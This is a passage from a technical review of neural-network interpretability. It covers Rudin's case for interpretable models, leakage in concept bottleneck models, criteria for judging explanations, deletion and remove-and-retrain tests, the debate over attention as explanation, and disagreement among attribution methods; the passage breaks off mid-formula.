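Some researchers now train language models, called activation verbalisers, to take a model's activations as input and describe them in words. Like a probe, a verbaliser reads activations, but a probe covers only the property it was trained on, whereas a user can ask a verbaliser many questions. Like an SAE, it is a second trained system with its own errors. If the verbaliser is a further-trained copy of the model under study, its descriptions also resemble self-reports. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some internal computations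 may have no faithful description in human language, in which case a fluent answer would be misleading however well the verbaliser was trained.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that whether a method is intrinsic or post hoc indicates how far to trust its results. For decisions about matters such as parole and medical care, she recommends intrinsically interpretable models instead of black boxes explained after the fact. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated to comprehend or its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a constrained form, such as a short list of rules.

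Rudin first argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age or income. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate.

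She then argues that a post hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate, simpler model that imitates the black box. If it imitated the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly while relying on different features from the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a linear model that used race could still match many of the COMPAS scores.

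Even a correct explanation can be uninformative. Rudin shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same. The heatmaps show which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it.

Her remaining premises concern practice. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to adjust for it themselves, and many may not know this. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Anyone looking for faults in an explained black box has to check two models instead of one.

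The premise about accuracy has good support for tabular data, the source of Rudin's detailed cases. For images, she makes the weaker claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. The premise about faithfulness holds for explanations that imitate a whole model, but many interpretability claims are narrower. For example, "the output does not depend on x2" is completely true of the toy network, though it could not replace the network. The practical objections are partly about secrecy and the number of inputs. Publishing the inputs to COMPAS would show judges what it omits, and people would make just as many typing errors entering 130 inputs into a transparent model.

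### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

Rudin's conclusion also depends on the claim that an interpretable model's own explanations match what it computes. This is clearly true of a list of three rules, because the rules are the computation. It is less clear for a concept bottleneck model, because its concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they stand for, which researchers call leakage.

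*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a small artificial task. The model must learn two true-or-false concepts, c1 and c2, and output c1 OR c2. In models that can give scores between 0 and 1, leakage appears as extra structure in the distribution of c1 scores, beyond a simple split into present and absent.

Suppose the model scores c1 at 0.9 when c1 is present. When c1 is absent, the score is 0.3 if c2 is present and 0.1 if it isn't. A user would read both 0.1 and 0.3 as "c1 is absent". But the final layer can answer correctly every time by checking whether the c1 score exceeds 0.2, without using the c2 score. A user who sees 0.3 and corrects it to 0 would change the answer from true to false, even though c1 is still absent and c2 is still present.

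*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective. The objective rewards the model if each concept can be recovered from its assigned component, but does not prevent the component from also holding other information. As a result, the concept does not fully explain the component, and changing the component may change more than the concept. The paper proposes adding a term that penalises information unrelated to the concept, and reports that this makes the models easier to interpret and correct.

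Restricting concept scores to 0 and 1 weakens leakage but does not eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). For instance, a model could mark a concept wrongly in a regular pattern that the final layer can use.

Preventing leakage can also reduce accuracy, because a strict bottleneck blocks any information that the list of concepts leaves out. Barez and colleagues describe concept embedding models, which recover the lost accuracy by passing a larger vector for each concept. These larger vectors also carry information that nobody can interpret. Engineers therefore face a version of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability that Rudin calls a myth, at least when they cannot list all the relevant concepts.

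*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) questions whether leakage is as harmful as its critics claim. Its experiments include a model with 22 activations aligned with concepts and 500 more without assigned meanings, through which much information can bypass the concepts. Leaky models did not score as less interpretable on traditional measures. The paper concludes that, when the concept list is incomplete, it is unclear which definition of interpretability leakage violates, and that many complaints about leakage are therefore unfalsifiable. It also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, since human experts often explain only part of their reasoning.

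This is a fair reply to the vague complaint that leakage makes a model "less interpretable". The complaint about corrections is more specific, and researchers can test it by changing one concept score and checking whether the answer changes in ways the concept doesn't justify. It also matters where the extra information is, because a user can see that 500 unnamed activations are unexplained but cannot see that a score labelled "wing colour" contains other information.

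### Self-explaining models and the cost in performance

Other self-explaining models have similar problems. Räuker and colleagues cite three requirements for these models' explanations: they should be understandable to people, describe the decision correctly, and be similar for similar inputs. Studies have found that some of these models give unfaithful explanations and that others are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. Räuker and colleagues regard building a model that meets all three requirements as an open challenge.

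Ji and colleagues favour self-interpretable networks but accept that these often contain opaque parts. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, an ordinary deep network may turn the image into concept scores. Ji and colleagues recommend using post hoc methods to look for weaknesses in such parts. If a simple self-interpretable model has an explanation that is known to be correct, researchers can also use the model to check whether a post hoc method finds the same explanation.

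Speith points out that a decision tree or rule list with very many parts also becomes a black box and may itself need post hoc methods. Intrinsic interpretability is therefore partly a matter of degree. Rudin accepts this too, describing a spectrum of models from fully transparent to lightly constrained.

The loss in performance varies with the design. Capsule networks use groups of neurons to represent objects. The length of a group's activation vector gives the probability that an object is present, and its direction encodes properties such as colour. According to Räuker and colleagues, these networks did very well on handwritten digits but, as of 2022, had not been competitive on datasets harder than CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Sparsity can reduce performance much less. In some cases, engineers can remove almost 99% of a network's weights with little loss. That makes the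 connections easier to trace, but one study that Räuker and colleagues cite found that the remaining neurons were no easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues say that when sparsity does reduce accuracy, using a larger model can restore it.

Rudin's argument is therefore strongest where a short, fully readable model performs as well as a complicated one, as in her example of predicting arrests. It gives much less support for trusting a large network on the grounds that the network has a concept layer or generates its own explanations.

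### Other possible guides to reliability

Speith suggests that Rudin's criticism applies mostly to model-agnostic methods, which ignore a model's internals. Model-specific methods use the internals and so tend to be more faithful, but this isn't guaranteed. Barez and colleagues note that some attribution methods are insensitive to a model's parameters, even though the parameters determine what the model computes.

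Søgaard makes the stronger claim that only global methods can be unfaithful, which follows from his definitions. A global method fits parameters to imitate something, so it can imitate it badly. A local method only computes a quantity, such as a gradient, which people may misinterpret but which is not itself wrong. For example, the toy network's zero gradient is correct, but people could easily draw the wrong conclusion from it.

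LIME is a problem for this scheme. Søgaard classifies it as local because it needs only one input, but it works by fitting a linear model to the network's responses, and the fit can be poor. Saying that a misread gradient is not unfaithful also does not help a user who has been misled by one.

Speith instead proposes making fidelity a dimension of the taxonomy, so that a reader can look up how closely a method's explanations match the model. But a method's fidelity can differ from one model to another. LIME's linear model fits the toy network perfectly at x1 = x2 = 1, but no linear model can fit a network that outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is on. To find out whether a particular explanation is faithful, a reader has to test it on the model it explains.

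## The criteria that reviews propose for judging a result

A method's category does not determine whether its results are correct, so several reviews propose criteria for judging the results. These criteria cover the strength of the evidence for a claim and the properties that a good explanation should have. The lists overlap heavily, but they use different names for the same criterion and sometimes give different criteria the same name.

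### How strong the evidence is

Räuker and colleagues rank evaluations from weak to strong. Suppose feature visualisation produces a picture for some neuron. In the weakest kind of evaluation, a person looks at the picture, thinks it resembles a dog, and concludes that the neuron detects dogs. A better evaluation derives a prediction from that conclusion and confirms it, for example that the neuron is more active on photographs with dogs than on those without. The conclusion could still be wrong, since a neuron that responds to all furry animals would probably pass the same test. The strongest evaluation uses the explanation to do something with the network, such as constructing inputs that fool it or editing it so that its behaviour changes as predicted.

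Räuker and colleagues favour a benchmark in which an adversary implants a flaw in a network and other people use an interpretability tool to look for it. Since the flaw is known in advance, the benchmark can measure whether the tool helped anyone find it.

Reviews also ask researchers to say how uncertain an interpretation is. Researchers can estimate this by repeating the analysis, comparing it with random baselines and simpler methods, and searching for cases where the interpretation fails. The examples used to test a method should be chosen at random or by someone trying to make the method fail. Hand-picked successes make a method look better than it is and draw research towards methods that can explain only the simplest parts of a network. Finally, methods should work on large models, because small networks that do simple tasks have few practical uses, and engineers can sometimes replace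 them with a transparent model.

Lee, Liu and colleagues borrow three standards from science in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). A claim is falsifiable if a test could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism on every run and the interpretation also holds for other kinds of input. It is predictive if it implies what the model will do in untested conditions.

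The main example is a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest that the model is biased, or "male", which would not. Both readings fit all the training data. Changing the neuron's activation doesn't distinguish them, because both imply that the neuron produces the masculine form. They differ only in what they predict for new cases, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

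Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards, and none meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are judgements rather than test scores, and the paper supports its ratings of SAEs in much more detail than its ratings of probes. SAEs fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on the data used to train them. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that was found with chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. A method can also earn a "yes" for reproducibility without showing what the network uses. In the toy network, a probe would read x2 from h3 correctly on every run, even though the output does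 not depend on x2.

### What a good explanation should be like

Another approach is to list the properties of a good explanation and find a metric for each. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed metrics that a computer can calculate without human participants. They went through 1,459 articles, found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 families. Each family measures one or more of seven properties:

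- Parsimony: the explanation is short.
- Plausibility: it agrees with what people expect.
- Coverage: the method produces an explanation for every case.
- Fidelity: the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning.
- Continuity: similar inputs receive similar explanations.
- Consistency: repeating the method on the same input gives the same explanation.
- Efficiency: the method is fast and works on many kinds of model.

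More families directly measure fidelity (18) than any other property. Twelve measure plausibility, and only one or two measure each of coverage, consistency and efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues caution that these counts do not show how well researchers can measure a property, since one strong metric may be more useful than several weak ones. In 26 of the 41 families, the researcher only inspects the explanation or observes how the model runs, without changing the input or the model.

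The most common family of metrics, with 119 publications, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer, often a person's annotation, such as an outline of the bird in a photograph. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that such a metric tends to measure plausibility, even when researchers use it to measure fidelity. If a network recognises birds by the sky behind them, an accurate heatmap highlights the sky and gets a low score when compared with the bird's outline.

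Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for mechanistic work, where the explanation usually concerns components inside the network:

- Attribution faithfulness: the importance scores that a method gives to components match the effects of intervening on those components.
- Completeness: the identified components account for most of the behaviour.
- Stability: the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a rewording of the prompt.
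- Causal validity: the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and changing them has little effect on other behaviours.
- Human interpretability: people can understand the explanation and use it.

The two lists differ on completeness. Dembinsky and colleagues treat it as part of fidelity, because an explanation misrepresents a model whether it omits important features or includes irrelevant ones, and because the two errors are hard to measure separately. Barez and colleagues make completeness a separate dimension. Separating it makes more sense for circuits, because a circuit can be correct about the components it includes and still leave much of the behaviour unexplained. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

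The names of the criteria can also be misleading. Many papers use "stability" for what Dembinsky and colleagues call continuity. Others use "consistency" to mean that different models trained on the same data should receive similar explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because two models can reach the same answer by different reasoning, and truthful explanations of them would then differ.

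### Protocols and checklists

Barez and colleagues turn their dimensions into a protocol with five steps:

1. Specify the model, the layers, the behaviour and what will count as success.
2. Choose baselines, such as random directions in activation space or individual neurons.
3. Apply the method several times with different random seeds and settings.
4. Measure the result on all five dimensions.
5. Report every dimension, along with failures and behaviour that remains unexplained.

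The last step is meant to stop researchers from reporting only the metrics on which their method does well. But the protocol sets no minimum score. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may have no theoretical basis and that other metrics could be equally suitable. For instance, one of their completeness metrics is the share of inputs on which intervening on the components has an effect above a cut-off, so a researcher can raise the score by lowering the cut-off, without improving the explanation. Barez and colleagues also warn that measuring all five dimensions may be impractical in large studies, and that a method can do well on one task and badly on another.

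Dembinsky and colleagues also find that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. They recommend comparing each score with that of a random or naive explanation, which at least shows whether the method improves on that baseline.

Without common standards, studies can reach contradictory conclusions that are hard to reconcile. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their experimental methods prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop shared guidelines on a public platform and keep revising them.

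One example is a checklist for papers that claim to have found a minimal circuit, meaning one with no unnecessary parts. A language model reads the written explanation and checks whether it contains clear evidence for each of ten items. These include whether the circuit is small, necessary and sufficient, whether it holds up on new data, and whether the researchers compared it with a null baseline, which is the same analysis run where there is nothing to find.

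Lan and colleagues tried the checklist on a toy explanation of the circuit that completes the "Mary and John" sentence. It passed eight checks and failed two, because it included no evidence that the result was the same across several random seeds or initialisations and no exploration of ties during pruning.

Ties matter because a common way to find a small circuit is to repeatedly remove the component that makes the least difference. If two components are tied, the choice between them is arbitrary but can determine which circuit remains. In the toy network with x1 = 1, removing either h1 or h2 first leaves a circuit that contains only the other. A paper that reported one of these circuits without mentioning the tie would make it look like the only answer.

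The checklist tool covers what a paper reports, not whether its experiments were sound. Lan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an imaginary study of a medical model that flags possible heart attacks. The study appears careful, and auditors can reproduce its main results, but its researchers judge components only by how much they raise the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the logits for "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or push the model toward the wrong label. None of the ten checklist items covers whether the metric is suitable, so a paper with this fault could pass them all. Lan and colleagues say that guidelines should not serve as definitive checklists of correctness.

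### How the lists match

Most of the criteria in these lists correspond to one of the following:

- Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network actually computes. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for.
- Comparison with a null baseline shows whether a result depends on what the network learned.
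- Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter is changed.
- Causal support is evidence from interventions that a component is necessary (the behaviour disappears without it) or sufficient (the behaviour remains with that component alone).
- Identifiability is whether the evidence singles out one explanation among those that could fit.
- Breadth is the range of cases and models for which a result holds.
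- Simplicity is how little a person has to take in.
- Usefulness is whether the explanation helps someone to do something, such as predict or repair the model's behaviour.

| Criterion | Räuker and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Barez and colleagues | Lan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Tested predictions | Fidelity | Predictive | Attribution faithfulness | None |
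| Completeness | None | Fidelity | None | Completeness | Sufficiency |
| Null baseline | Random baselines | Randomisation tests | None | Step 2 of the protocol | Null baselines |
| Stability | Repeated trials | Continuity, consistency | Reproducible | Stability | Several seeds |
| Causal support | Predictable edits | Fidelity, by changing inputs | Falsifiable | Causal validity | Necessity, sufficiency, interventions |
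| Identifiability | None | None | Falsifiable | None | Ties in pruning |
| Breadth | Random or adversarial cases, large models | Coverage | Reproducible | Completeness | New data, no cherry-picking |
| Simplicity | None | Parsimony | None | Human interpretability | Small circuit |
| Usefulness | Engineering tasks | None | Predictive | Human interpretability | None |

The matches are approximate. For example, Lee and colleagues ask for falsifiable claims, but a falsifiable claim can still be false, and it gains causal support only when someone tests it. They discuss identifiability under the same heading, because several features may appear to cause one behaviour with no principled way to choose between them. Three of the lists omit identifiability, so two different explanations could do equally well on all three.

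The agreement between the lists is also weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because some of the works share authors. Fazl Barez is an author of three of the five, and two of those three also share Michael Lan and Narmeen Fatimah Oozeer.

### Why the criteria can conflict

A complete explanation may be too complicated to be useful. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem with graphs that trace how features influence one another on a single prompt. These can have so many nodes and connections that researchers have to prune or group them to follow the graphs. However, pruning may remove part of the mechanism.

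How much to prune depends on the purpose. The ten most important components may be enough to give a rough idea of how a model completes a sentence. But a researcher who wants to rule out a hidden route to a harmful output cannot ignore the other components, because the route might run through them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) points out that the complexity of an explanation depends on the person interpreting it and that no universal measure of it exists, so researchers have no standard way to measure how much simplicity they gain by pruning.

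Simplicity can also conflict with causal support. Barez and colleagues observe that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. In the toy network with x1 = 1, no circuit is all three if "small" means having no part that could be removed. The unit h1 is sufficient but not necessary. The pair h1 and h2 is necessary and sufficient but not small, because either unit alone is sufficient.

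Different measures of the same criterion can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures apply to explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. One keeps only those parts and checks whether the model's score stays high, while the other removes them and checks whether the score falls.

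Suppose a model scores loan applications, giving 0.8 points if either a payslip or a tax return shows a steady income and another 0.2 if the applicant has never missed a payment. An applicant who has both proofs of income and has never missed a payment scores 1. One explanation of this score is the payslip, and another is the payment record.

| Explanation | Score with only this item | Score without this item |
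|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 0.8 | 1 |
| Payment record | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The first measure ranks the payslip higher, because the payslip alone preserves most of the score. The second ranks the payment record higher, because removing it lowers the score, while removing the payslip changes nothing as long as the tax return is still there. Both measures are correct about the model, but they test different claims.

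Similar disagreements occur when researchers test a circuit in a language model by replacing the activations outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits on four language-model tasks. A common faithfulness score ranked the circuit that behaved worse on new data above the other in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. A circuit can score well because it still works when the activations around it are altered, even if it reproduces the intact model's behaviour less well.

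Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of measure by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure a US bank proposed for selecting these reasons. The legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others.

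## Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers should test whether an explanation matches what the model computes (faithfulness) separately from whether it convinces people (plausibility), because it can do either without the other.

A text generator can write a plausible explanation that isn't faithful, for example by mentioning a bird's red crest whether or not the classifier used it. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who receives such an explanation with a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. This may be the worst possible case, because the judge will take the explanation for the model's reasoning.

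An accurate heatmap can also look like a mistake. For the network that recognises birds by the sky behind them, an accurate heatmap highlights the sky. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person who sees an odd heatmap cannot tell whether the network or the heatmap is at fault.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. If people could recognise a faithful explanation on sight, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are not evidence of faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, but the highlights would have nothing to do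 with the model's reasoning.

They expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, so they prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

### Deleting inputs

A deletion test uses a heatmap to rank the inputs. The researcher replaces the highest-ranked input with a neutral value, such as grey, records the model's score, and repeats this down the ranking. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly.

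Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "zebra". A researcher divides the photograph into four patches and compares two heatmaps. Heatmap A ranks the patches body, head, grass, sky, and heatmap B ranks them in the opposite order.

| Patches deleted | Score, following heatmap A | Score, following heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
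| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Over the three middle rows, the score averages 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, so A does much better. The opposite test keeps only the top-ranked inputs and checks whether the score stays high. The table already contains the result, because deleting three patches leaves one. The body alone, which A ranks first, scores 0.60, while the sky alone scores 0.15. Researchers call the drop after deletion comprehensiveness and the score from the kept inputs sufficiency. The two tests agree here, but they can disagree when one input substitutes for another, as with the payslip and the tax return in the loan example.

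A researcher can also delete each patch separately and compare the drops with the heatmap's scores. Barez and colleagues measure attribution faithfulness in this way, as the correlation between importance scores and the measured effects of interventions. They propose it for components inside a network, but it works equally well for inputs. One suitable correlation is Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair:

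τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose the separate drops are 0.50 for the body, 0.20 for the head, 0.10 for the grass and 0.05 for the sky. A heatmap that ranks them body, grass, head, sky puts five of the six pairs in the right order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Heatmap A scores 1 and heatmap B scores −1.

Deleting inputs one at a time misses the effect of inputs that can substitute for each other, such as the payslip and the tax return. A heatmap that rated both documents highly would correlate poorly with the effects measured this way, although the two documents together account for most of the applicant's score. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this problem to an assumption behind heatmaps in general, that different parts of the input contribute independently.

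### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that they use inputs unlike anything in the network's training data. The zebra network may never have been trained on a photograph containing a grey rectangle. If any such rectangle raised the network's road-sign score, deleting the sky might lower the zebra score to 0.3, and heatmap B would seem to have marked something important.

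*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be. The image classifier ResNet-50 was correct on 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour reduced its accuracy to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, so the loss of information cannot explain the original network's fall to 0.5%.

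Their reply to the objection is a test called remove and retrain (ROAR):

1. Train a network and compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. In every image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

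Lower accuracy indicates better heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues ran the test on three photograph collections and trained five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network) did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work. SmoothGrad, which averages the heatmaps of 15 noisy copies of an image, also did no better than random. Two variants did far better, one that squares the heatmaps before averaging them and one that takes their variance. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported a similar result on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When pixels were removed in the order given by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy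 did not drop until 70% of them were gone.

Retraining creates a difficulty of its own, because the heatmaps describe the original network and the test measures a new one. Hooker and colleagues accept this limitation, but argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted inputs were very probably informative to the original network too. They support ROAR with an artificial dataset in which each example has 16 features:

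x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10.

The label depends only on whether z is positive. The vector a is nonzero in only four positions, so only four features depend on z. All 16 features share the noise η in different proportions d, and each also has its own separate noise ε. Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but when they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

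They count this as a success for ROAR, but the original model does use those 12 features. The shared noise is about ten times as large as the signal, and a least-squares model uses the 12 features to estimate the noise in each example and subtract it from the other four. Deleting them damages that model, but a retrained model can manage without them by comparing the four informative features with one another. The simple deletion test therefore better shows what the trained model depends on, while ROAR measures what information the data still contain. ROAR can also miss redundant features, since a retrained network can switch from a deleted feature to its duplicate.

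ROAR is also sensitive to the shape of the deleted region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs without using any heatmap. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28% when they formed one random rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

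Heatmaps that form compact blobs therefore have an advantage, whether or not they are faithful. Song and colleagues blurred existing heatmaps in two ways, using no information about the network or the image. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons with one method and 74 with the other. It cannot have made the heatmaps more informative about the network. In symbols,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X),

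where A is the heatmap, Ã is the blurred heatmap, X is the image, Z stands for the network and the attribution method, and I is the amount of information that two things share.

In an extreme case, each image has two pixels, each black or white at random, and the label always equals the first pixel. Some networks rely on the second pixel, so heatmaps that correctly show what each network uses will sometimes point to it. Heatmaps that always point to the first pixel contain no information about the networks, yet they get a perfect ROAR score.

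A later test called remove and debias (ROAD) is designed to prevent the shape of the deleted region from revealing information, but blurring the heatmaps improved its results in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tend to remove whole objects, so part of their success may come from shape. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report how blurry the heatmaps are alongside any ROAR score. For a claim about one trained network, a reasonable compromise is to delete regions without retraining and compare the result with that of deleting random regions of the same size and shape. This makes it less likely that the grey area alone explains the difference.

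### The dispute over attention

Attention weights seem likely to be faithful, because a network uses them to combine its inputs. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers. The network computes a vector for each word and uses an average of these vectors, weighted by attention, to produce its answer. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the answer.

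They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the weights agreed with the gradients for each word. The averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks such as judging film reviews and answering questions about news stories. The weights agreed just as weakly with the effect of leaving out each word. In a simpler network that processes every word separately, the averages for gradients were higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, probably because a recurrent network's vector for one word also carries information about the words around it.

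"Attention is not Explanation" tests in two ways whether attention weights matter to a network's answer. The first test shuffles the weights among the words of each text. The second searches for weights that are as different as possible from the originals but leave the answer almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and an alternative set favoured "was", but with both sets the network gave the review a score of 0.01 for being positive. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the score by a median of 0.006.

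Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the results on agreement but reject the conclusion drawn from swapping the weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, and nobody had shown that a trained network would ever produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide one explanation without being the only one. They ran four tests on tasks with two possible answers.

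They first made the network weight all words equally. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes in hospital records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for sorting news articles. If a network hardly relies on attention, swapping its attention weights will naturally have little effect, so they dropped the two news datasets. They then retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. The weights varied widely for records of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

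In the third test, they gave the trained weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. Finally, they trained an entire second network to give the same answers as the first while attending to different words. On film reviews, it matched the original's F1 score (0.905 against 0.902) with very different attention. But the simpler network scored only 0.700 with the second network's weights, compared with 0.905 with the originals. The same happened on two of the other three datasets.

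The third test shows that trained attention picks out informative words, but not that the original network relied on them, since the score comes from another network. The fourth test is also hard to use as evidence against attention. If a second network attends to different words and gives the same answers, the two may reason differently, and each set of weights could be faithful to its own network. Counting this as a failure assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption. Still, Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their second networks should worry anyone who treats attention as the one true account of a decision.

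In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained text classifiers and measured how the answers changed. Larger weights sometimes mattered more, but rankings that used gradients often predicted the effects better. They conclude that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Its faithfulness also depends on the task. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) cites work in which attention agreed with other importance measures when a model compared two texts, but was not faithful when the model classified a single text.

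Researchers have since tried to improve attention as an explanation as well as test it. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several changes, such as taking into account the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. It also cites the objection that people who want to know the importance of inputs could use attribution methods designed for that purpose. Attention is still used as a partial explanation. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses it to show which sentences in a legal case matter for a prediction, and checks them by deleting the sentences with the highest weights. This approach is sensible because the evidence doesn't justify accepting or rejecting attention in general. The 2019 experiments are also only indirect evidence about current language models, which have many attention heads in successive layers.

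### When attribution methods disagree

People who use attribution methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who work with such methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all said that the raw scores of different methods are not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

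Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. If one method ranks income, debt and age highest and another ranks debt, income and postcode highest, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several kinds of model and data. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

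Methods can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, a review of the theory, sort attribution methods into seven families, each with its own formula. In the perturbation family, the score of input i is

a_i = Σ w_S · [F(S with i) − F(S)],

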